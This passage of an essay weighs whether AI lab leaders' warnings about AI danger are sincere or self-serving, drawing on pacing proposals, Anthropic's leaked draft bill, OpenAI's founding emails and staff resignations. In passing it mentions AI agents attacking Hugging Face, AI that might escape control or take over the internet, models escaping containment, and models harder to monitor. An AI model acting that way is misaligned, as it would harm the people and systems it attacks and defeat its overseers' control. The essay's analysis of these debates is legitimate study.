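He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Now he proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which would need government help.
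- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In an interview the same weekend, Altman also argued for pacing, accepted that AI might escape human control and suggested that the leading companies were discussing joint action, according to Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. On 23 September he attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes both chief executives as wanting regulation and independent testing before release. Altman had called prior approval disastrous 16 months earlier. Testing is a milder demand, because a tester can report a danger without having the power to stop the release, but he had clearly moved back towards his 2023 position.

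OpenAI also told the AP that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is a stronger signal than a speech because it delays the next product, but how strong depends on how long it lasted and what it covered. OpenAI released a new leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the pause was either short or did not affect models that were already far along.

### The people who rejected the warnings

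President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Huang called the worries "made up" (Martindale 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Chinese authorities also dismissed them, which fits badly with Trump's claim, because they would have had reason to encourage an American scare that helped China.

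These men had interests too. AI investment had been driving much of American economic growth, which any president wants credit for, and Trump had made deals that tied the economy more closely to the technology companies' success. Sacks is a technology investor. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that labs need for training, so a slowdown would hurt it more directly than almost any other company. Huang had been just as calm in 2023, when his interest was the same, so outsiders can't tell conviction from self-interest in his case either.

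In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AI companies, took Huang to be arguing that companies would not release products until they were safe. Marcus replied that OpenAI was burning cash and had already released GPT-6 Astra, although it was harder to monitor than the model before it. He also rejected the frightening forecasts, saying that the idea of AI attacking people on its own was speculation. By mid-September the public was more worried than he was. A Politico poll he cites found that nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

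On 29 September, two days after the AP published its report, Trump hosted the companies' leaders at the White House. Six of them signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering giving the accord legal force. Nvidia took part in the meeting, where Zuckerberg spoke about the need for the public to trust that the technology works as intended, a milder tone than he had taken in 2016.

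### Testing the capture argument on the proposals

Writers on the left and the right made versions of the capture argument that month. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence was concentrating AI in fewer hands and making it less transparent.

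The argument becomes testable as a question about texts. Would the rules that a company proposes burden its rivals more than the company itself?

| Proposal | Who would bear it | Heavier on rivals than on the proposer? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models (Altman, 2023) | OpenAI first, then anyone catching up | Possibly, since newcomers would need a licence before they could compete |
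| Outside evaluators inside companies (Amodei, September 2026) | Every leading lab | No, and Anthropic went first |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress (Amodei, September 2026) | Leading labs in democratic countries | Possibly, since challengers could not catch up by sprinting |
| Draft bill (Anthropic, leaked October 2026) | Mainly labs with over $500 million in revenue | Slightly, for the smallest companies covered |
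| Wait before using a new model for AI research (Amodei, November 2026) | Whoever has just advanced the frontier | No, it falls hardest on the leader |

The limit on pace fits the capture argument best. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every lab slows down by the same amount, the leading company keeps its lead. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on such things among themselves, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". But someone worried about the risks would also propose a joint slowdown, because a lab that slows down alone loses its lead and barely changes the total risk. The text of the proposal is therefore not enough to tell the two motives apart.

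### The bill Anthropic drafted

The leaked draft is better evidence because it contains legal language that Anthropic had not meant the public to see. Politico published the 37-page document on 16 October 2026. It was labelled "Privileged & Confidential" and never mentioned Anthropic. In *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, Rijo (2026) could not confirm where the draft came from, but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon acknowledged that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. He said it put into legal language the policies that Anthropic had advocated for months. Amodei had set out those policies in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

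The draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Its main duties fell on the biggest developers, which would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The Commerce Department would be the regulator, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

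On its face, this is not a scheme against small rivals. Anthropic was earning far more than $500 million, so it would have faced the full requirements, as would OpenAI and Google, while most start-ups would have been exempt from the main ones. Companies just over the threshold would bear the highest cost relative to revenue. If compliance cost $30 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company earning $600 million, but about 0.05% for one earning $65 billion, as Anthropic was in September. This disadvantage is real but small compared with the cost of training a leading model, which already keeps most companies out.

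Critics said Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Both would make companies hire outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, with no licences or standards. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules afterwards.

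Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", focused on how the government could stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or to the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the danger would be the reason for the case, but the wording gives the developer's lawyers an argument that the government's lawyers lack. The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to block a frontier model.

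Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates research. But on the points Calvin raised, Anthropic was asking for lighter treatment of the leading labs than they might otherwise face. The text fits one version of the capture argument well, in which a company supports a weak rule to prevent a stronger one. The usual version, in which the company wants to burden its rivals, fails here because OpenAI and Google would also have benefited.

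Hashim traced the draft to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. In June, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 at 90 minutes' notice. A company with that experience would want an angry official to have to go through a court. But Cimino said the court procedure would not replace the government's export controls or national security powers. The government had used export controls in June, so the draft would not have protected Anthropic against a repeat.

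Cimino replied that the risk thresholds came straight from California law, and that some members of Congress would not pass any bill that left the states free to regulate (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He compared the court procedure with emergency orders against dangerous workplaces or chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that those dangers are limited, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft.

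The draft is dated 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei warned that an AI swarm might soon take over the internet. Cimino said the ideas in the September essay were too new to turn into legal language. That is plausible for limits on the pace of progress, but a bill can let a regulator update its standards without any new ideas. The draft was milder than Amodei's public request, just as OpenAI's lobbyists in 2023 asked in writing for milder rules than their chief executive was calling for in public.

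### Amodei's second essay

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The call for a floor was a clear change from the October draft. The outcry probably contributed to this change, although Amodei had also campaigned in 2025 against a proposal to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal one.

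He proposed that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The proposed legal wait was four to six times as long as the one Anthropic was willing to adopt alone. It would bind Anthropic too, so the proposal was not an attempt to burden only its rivals. The shorter wait shows how much of its lead Anthropic was prepared to risk without the others.

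Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the slowdown Anthropic was willing to accept extremely small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's position to suggesting 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI began to improve itself, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

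### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In October, Alexander argued that the cynical explanations of such warnings were "clearly false": that the companies were advertising, that they were distracting people from other harms, or that they were seeking regulatory capture.

He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, now campaigns about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award, left Google in 2023 to do the same, though as a former Google employee he is not an outsider to the industry.

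This refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear. Karpf (2026) makes a better objection in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, because he agrees that the insiders are sincere. He argues that nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, so its members' agreement is no reason for others to believe them. That is a good reason not to count each resignation letter as separate evidence, but it can't explain the survey results, since most academic researchers aren't Rationalists. However, a survey respondent who gives a 10% chance of disaster doesn't necessarily think it is near, or that Anthropic's preferred rules are the right ones.

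Alexander also shows that the leaders had these worries before they had companies. Besides the 2013 debate, he quotes a 2017 podcast, recorded when Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI. Amodei said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. That is close to what he proposed in 2026, so he did not invent the idea to suit a share sale. The argument is weaker for Altman, who was also worried in 2015 but has since asked for licences, rejected them and asked for rules again. A leader's early sincerity also doesn't guarantee that his company's lawyers will later draft bills in the same spirit.

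His last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have sometimes backfired. Fear of Anthropic's models contributed to the government's action against them in June, and a public that expects AI to destroy humanity is unlikely to want less regulation. But people do try self-serving strategies that fail, and the argument depends on the companies gaining little.

The AP's experts and former government evaluators thought the companies gained a good deal. They could score political points before the midterm elections, look like cautious market leaders when they needed capital, and set the terms of their own oversight while no law existed. The last claim has the best support, since the White House accord was voluntary and Anthropic had written its own bill. The claim about capital rests mostly on timing, and Anthropic had been asking for regulation for years, including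 when it gave SB 1047 qualified support, long before it had shares to list.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that exist today, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Her criticism may be true of military uses, which Amodei's September essay hardly discussed. The AP also listed hacking by AI agents among the neglected subjects, but the essay centered on a hacking incident.

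Investors did not seem to mind the talk of slowing down. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and in the week before the second essay the price briefly fell below that. On the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the waiting period and the delay in training, the price rose about 8% to $98.85. Shareholders may have welcomed the caution, or they may have noticed, as Häggström did, that the company was giving up little.

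## Private emails, court papers and resignations

What lab leaders said before they had anything to sell, and in messages they did not expect strangers to read, is more direct evidence of their beliefs than share prices or draft bills. The record is patchy, consisting of an edited transcript, some interviews and blog posts, emails that came out because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, and the accounts of people who quit.

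### Before they ran AI companies

On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a long discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that feared advanced AI would destroy humanity. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the recording before publishing it. Alexander cites the meeting as evidence that lab leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies.

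The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, supports only part of that. Amodei agreed in principle that an AI could pursue a worthless goal such as making paperclips, and that most possible AIs would have such goals. But he spent much of the day arguing against MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was far more pessimistic. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to please people by making them smile, then fills the universe with smiling faces once it is powerful enough. Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. He suspected that many potentially world-ending AIs would first make crippling mistakes about how the world works. He also thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety, which Yudkowsky denied. The reception of Amodei's warnings in 2026 suggests that Yudkowsky was closer to right about that.

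By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a non-profit with about 55 staff. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk", an unlikely but terrible outcome, and rejected the view that it would happen by default. He put the chance that safety would prove manageable at perhaps more than 50%. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. He was not trying to slow AI down and thought he might be speeding it up a little.

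His position has changed over 13 years, and by 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down. His alarm grew as the systems did, as an honest observer's would, but Anthropic's commercial interests grew over the same years. The early record therefore can't show that each later warning matched his evidence. He also told Wiblin, "Personally, I've no interest in getting rich from AGI", but he was at a non-profit then, so saying it required no sacrifice.

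Altman sounded more frightened than Amodei at first. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a February 2015 blog post, he argued that a superhuman machine could wipe people out without being evil. It might need the resources they use, much as people wash their hands without hating the bacteria. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger because it seemed far away.

Altman, however, was closer to the business than Amodei had been in 2013. On 25 May 2015, three months after that post, he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't, and that someone other than Google should therefore build it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", which became OpenAI. He was already planning this company by early June, when *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quoted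 him as saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

His private and public views of the danger still matched. In the emails, though, he also concluded that he should build the technology he feared, which he had not said in the February post.

### Recruiting in OpenAI's founding emails

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024. Court exhibits and two OpenAI blog posts have since made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, including Altman's May 2015 message.

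Emails between OpenAI's founders are unusually plain evidence of why they worded their announcements as they did. In November 2015 Greg Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch post and wrote that the message most needed to appeal to "the research community (or at least the subset we want to hire)". Musk wanted to win over the general public as well. But on 8 December, three days before the launch, he told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

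OpenAI had no technology to boast about, so Musk's draft described a non-profit that would spread AI's benefits widely, and it admitted that the outcome was uncertain and the pay low. Musk hoped this message would appeal to the best researchers, who could get more money elsewhere, so the admissions were not necessarily against OpenAI's interest. Recruiting can therefore encourage modesty and moral seriousness as well as large claims about capability.

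Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk wanted a much bigger number, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. He said the commitment was real because he would cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI (2024) wrote that by March 2024 the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The announcement may have been honest in 2015, if Musk meant his promise, but he picked the figure for how it would sound. Other people repeated it as money OpenAI already had. Wiblin's introduction to the 2017 interview, for example, said OpenAI had "$1b at their disposal".

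The best-known of these exchanges, about openness, began on 2 January 2016, when Musk forwarded a message from someone who thought OpenAI's promise to share its technology was dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. The published copy hides the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails reproduces a reply in the exchange signed "Demis", so the critic was probably Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Until then, he wrote, sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

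When a fact checker for *Wired* asked that March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying that OpenAI thought it best to give research away in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The public answer was true but left out recruitment, the reason that flattered the lab least.

The same emails make OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 look less like an improvised stunt. In November 2015, more than three years earlier, Altman had proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. He also wanted the researchers' employment contracts to refer to the rule.

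In May 2015 Altman promised Musk that the lab would "aggressively support all regulation". In June he told Musk that the "regulation letter" should wait until the lab was under way. He could then publish it with a message saying that starting the lab had made him think about the constraints the world needed. Altman was planning when to speak about regulation, but nothing in the exchange suggests that he privately opposed it.

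### Whether the claims bring in recruits

There is much less evidence that such messages work than that the founders wanted them to. The most useful figures are in an email Brockman sent in February 2016. OpenAI was offering new staff a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. One candidate who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook was close to accepting, though he worried about the pay cut. A member of the founding team had joined OpenAI despite a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's lab.

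Something other than salary attracted these people, perhaps the mission, the other researchers or stock in Y Combinator, Altman's start-up investment firm. OpenAI let them take the stock instead of the bonus, and Brockman thought it could end up worth far more. Still, OpenAI raised every founding member's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch, because it had heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers.

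Nobody seems to have directly measured how public statements affect recruiting, for example by asking recruits which ones had influenced them or by comparing job applications before and after a bold claim. Musk thought results mattered too. In February 2016 he wrote that OpenAI needed a significant achievement within six to nine months, enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". This is only one founder's opinion, though he had long experience of hiring engineers.

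### Bold forecasts in private

If lab leaders inflate their public forecasts, their private ones should be more cautious, but in the OpenAI emails they often are not. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind probably had a better than 10% chance of creating "a deep mind", presumably human-level AI, within two or three years. Sutskever replied more cautiously that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

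Seventeen months later, Sutskever was bolder than Musk had been. His updates from the summer of 2017, which OpenAI (2024) included in a second batch of emails, contain several forecasts with deadlines.

| Sutskever's private forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Master the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | July 2017 | Done on 11 August 2017 |
| "Completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) | August 2017 | Missed |
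| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed by about six years |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed |
| Convincing chatbots that would still fail the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly met by GPT-3 |

He also thought that within four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, if someone had found the right algorithm. He thought finding it would take another two to four years, and he expected the hardware to cost less than $10 billion in total.

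Forecasts this bold, in messages the writer had no reason to expect would become public, are good evidence that the optimism was real. They weaken the idea that lab leaders know better and exaggerate for outsiders. But Musk was one of OpenAI's main donors, and Sutskever also asked for money in the July email. He wanted to increase the lab's graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, and wrote that if OpenAI could secure the funding, it had a real chance of shaping how AGI began. A private email to a donor is still a sales pitch, and it lacks the check of a second audience that Farrell and Gibbons described.

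OpenAI had internal arguments the same year, The New Yorker reported in April 2026, in a passage that Alexander quotes. Amodei had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. By Hedley's account, Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

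Brockman wrote in 2015 that he wanted people to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution, so the two aims were mixed from the start. Hedley's story is a nine-year-old recollection from someone on the losing side of the argument, so it should not carry much weight by itself. It is more useful as evidence about Amodei, whose 2026 proposal closely resembles the plan his adviser presented, and that presentation was not meant to impress anyone outside OpenAI.

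Many of Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. If the colleagues are right, Altman's private remarks reveal little more about his beliefs than his public ones.

### Employees who gave up shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. The refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. Employees don't own their shares until they have worked there for six months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

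Such a sacrifice works as a costly signal because it costs a sincere person less than a faker. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. If the disaster would come before he could spend the money, $2 million in shares would be worth $400,000 to him on average, but $1.9 million to a colleague who puts the chance at 5%. Few people with the colleague's view would give up the shares to make a point. The gap shrinks if employees can sell quickly, and a famous resignation can bring attention, work and speaking invitations. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. He also kept shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, though he accused both companies of racing. Still, he could have kept his Anthropic shares by waiting two months, and it is hard to explain why he didn't unless he meant what he wrote.

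Coxon's departure is evidence of his own beliefs, because he made a sacrifice to leave. His employers made none, so it is only indirect evidence of theirs. Executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", he wrote, but "I hear the same people express fear privately", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If that is accurate, lab leaders had been downplaying the danger, which is the opposite of what most critics of the warnings suspect. His sacrifice makes it unlikely that he invented the remarks, but he named nobody in that passage, and someone who is already frightened may hear ordinary worry as fear. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

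Some people who stayed agreed with him in public. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger gave up no shares by saying this, but he spoke under his own name while his employer was preparing to list its stock. Newport also recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That prediction was wrong, so an insider's sincerity doesn't guarantee accuracy.

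These employees' views are not independent of their leaders' either. VandeHei writes that Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and that his hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who pushed for the bomb and then tried to restrain its use. Staff who arrive worried, read that book and hear Amodei's fears will tend to share those fears. Their agreement is good evidence that Anthropic's public warnings match its internal culture, but much weaker evidence that the danger is as large as they think.

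### What other staff believe

Accounts of wider staff opinion rely on people who chose to talk. In February, Axios (2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who had quit in protest or gone public with their concerns. In August, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted Dan Shipper, head of the company Every, as saying there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. Shipper does not work at a lab and was passing on what he had heard. In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees think their companies' strongest models are unsafe to release.

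The November report covers far more people than a few resignations do, and it fits Anthropic's earlier statement that it did not plan to release its internal Model 2. But two dozen people who speak to a reporter are not a random sample, because worried staff have more reason to talk than contented ones. Contracts can bias the evidence the other way. If OpenAI asked other departing staff to choose between their shares and the right to criticise it, as it asked Kokotajlo, the silence of those who signed doesn't show that they were satisfied. An anonymous survey of everyone at a lab would settle much of this. Anthropic already polls its staff on how much faster its models make them work, so it could also ask how dangerous they think the models are and publish the answers.

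### Who chose the documents

Parties to a lawsuit publish what helps them. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking lines from Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers had obtained through the case. OpenAI had also quoted selectively in March 2024, when the main text of its post cut off Sutskever's sentence on openness after "totally OK to not share the science", just before the words about recruitment. Anyone who read on to the emails OpenAI had released could find the full sentence, which UPI (2024) printed that week, but most readers of the post would have missed the most revealing part.

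Several of the published emails also contain blacked-out passages, and Brockman's messages refer to phone calls and meetings that left no public record. People who write to colleagues have reputations to protect too, and a researcher who doubted the mission in 2016 had good reasons not to say so in an email to Musk. A private document is most convincing when it embarrasses the person who released it, as Sutskever's clause about recruitment did.

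## Which explanations fit the cases

Emails and resignations show what a few people believed at a few moments. The table compares the eight cases to test the six explanations more widely. "Up" means the speaker made AI sound stronger or more dangerous, and "down" means the opposite. An upward claim isn't always inflated. Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos, for example, mostly proved accurate.

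| Case and speaker | Direction | Kind of claim | Audience | Cost to the speaker | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 (OpenAI) | Up, with hedges | Danger | Press, researchers | Standing among researchers | Misuse came years later, mostly with better systems |
| GPT-3 to GPT-5, 2020–2025 (Altman) | Both | Capability, some forecasts | Users, press, investors | Little | Caution about ChatGPT held up; users refuted "PhD-level" in a day |
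| Dated forecasts, 2023–2026 (Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis) | Up | Forecast | Interviewers, officials, investors | Ridicule after a miss | Abilities often came late, effects on jobs later still |
| Gemini video, 2023 (Google) | Up | Capability | Customers, the public | A few days of bad press | Google confirmed that it had used still images and typed prompts |
| Llama 4, 2025 (Meta) | Up | Capability | Developers | Zuckerberg's trust in the team | The public version ranked 32nd, not second |
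| Claude Mythos, 2026 (Anthropic) | Up | Danger and capability | Software makers, governments | Nine weeks of general sales | Testers confirmed the skill; rivals matched it within months |
| AI research acceleration, 2026 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | Down, then up | Capability | Safety researchers, officials, investors | Little | METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed |
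| Regulation and slowdown, 2023–2026 (Altman, Amodei) | Up | Danger and forecast | Legislators, the public | Little for speeches, more for pauses | A voluntary accord, but no federal law |

Six of the eight cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and all eight became known because somebody made a striking claim, so they can count for or against an explanation but can't show how often it applies. The most useful cases are those where two explanations predict different things.

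### Modesty before launches

If lab leaders mainly want to protect their reputation for being right, we would expect them to play a model down just before a launch that lets outsiders check it. Boasting at that point about abilities anyone can test would count against this explanation.

Altman's remark in January 2023 that people were "begging to be disappointed" by GPT-4 best fits the explanation that leaders downplay a system to lower expectations before its launch. He had known for months how strong the model was, and the public would find out two months later. In July 2025 he lowered expectations again by warning that GPT-5 was not the model that had reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad. But the day before GPT-5's release, he called it a PhD-level expert. Google and Meta also exaggerated at launch, when people were most likely to check their claims. Altman's strongest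 warnings about GPT-3 and ChatGPT came when people were already using them, too late to lower expectations for a launch.

The two cases that fit credibility management also fit plain honesty. In both, the public believed something false or was about to, and an honest person would have corrected it. A better test, which none of the eight cases provides, would be a case where a leader had strong private results and no rumours to answer but still called the model weak before launch.

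### Boldness near funding rounds and listings

The investor explanation predicts bolder claims when a company is raising money. Altman's September 2024 essay on superintelligence fits, because OpenAI announced a large funding round nine days later. His PhD comparison also fits, because OpenAI was discussing a share sale at the time. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to list their shares within the same fortnight in June 2026. This fits the investor explanation only if warnings of danger impress investors.

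Altman was modest about OpenAI's systems in January 2023, in January 2025 and at dinner with reporters in August 2025, which counts against the explanation that leaders exaggerate to raise money. His conduct in September 2026 is stronger evidence against it. While warning of danger, he called a stock market listing "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*), and OpenAI postponed its own (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait, but someone warning of danger in order to sell shares would normally go on to sell them. Amodei's similar warning is weaker evidence of sincerity because Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion that same week.

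Most large companies don't act as if talking about AI's dangers attracts money. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly say about AI risks, estimated that 62% acknowledged none. Among the largest 100, the figure was 32%, and almost none of the 100 mentioned dangerous capabilities. But most of these companies don't sell AI models, so a warning about AI would not advertise anything they make.

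*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined annual reports to the US financial regulator and found that companies typically describe AI risks in general or hypothetical terms. Meta, for example, warned that there could be "no assurance" that AI would improve its products. Anthropic's listing document was much more specific, naming a threshold for AI-accelerated research that the company might be about to cross. Investors could read that as a boast, but lawyers could equally have insisted on it, since leaving a known risk out of such a document invites lawsuits. The filing is consistent with both explanations.

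Anthropic also passed up a chance to boast in the fortnight when it filed. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities, which could have made a dramatic headline. But METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and Anthropic had given it extra evidence supporting this reading. A company that only wanted to excite investors would have had little reason to do so. The modest reading was also reassuring to officials, so Anthropic did not necessarily act against its interest.

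### Danger claims and the rules they would bring

If leaders describe their systems to gain a regulatory advantage, we would expect them to warn of dangers when arguing for rules that favour their own company, and to understate a system's abilities when crossing a threshold would bring obligations. A company that supported rules burdening it as much as its rivals, or volunteered that it had crossed a threshold, would be evidence against this explanation.

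The clearest fit for the explanation that labs downplay their systems to avoid obligations is OpenAI's September 2022 paper. In it, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought heavy obligations. Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research looks similar, because Anthropic's own policy set a threshold at double speed.

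The rest of Anthropic's August report makes deliberate concealment less likely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the technology blog ai.rud.is, lists what changed in the 186-page report. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It still rated the risk from automated research low, but with noticeably less confidence, partly because its models had outgrown its best tests. A company that wanted to hide bad news could have left out much of this. The sentence about the factor of two was still more reassuring than the private evidence, but careless wording is a better explanation than deliberate concealment.

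The best support for the prediction that warnings will be tied to favourable rules is the bill Anthropic drafted, which would have overridden state laws and made it hard for the government to stop a model. Most of the other evidence counts against the prediction. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Altman rejected prior approval in 2025, when licences would have hindered more rivals than in 2023. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside companies applied to Anthropic first. The explanation also does little to account for Google's video, Meta's leaderboard score or Altman's boasts about GPT-5, none of which concerned a rule.

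### Mission language for recruits

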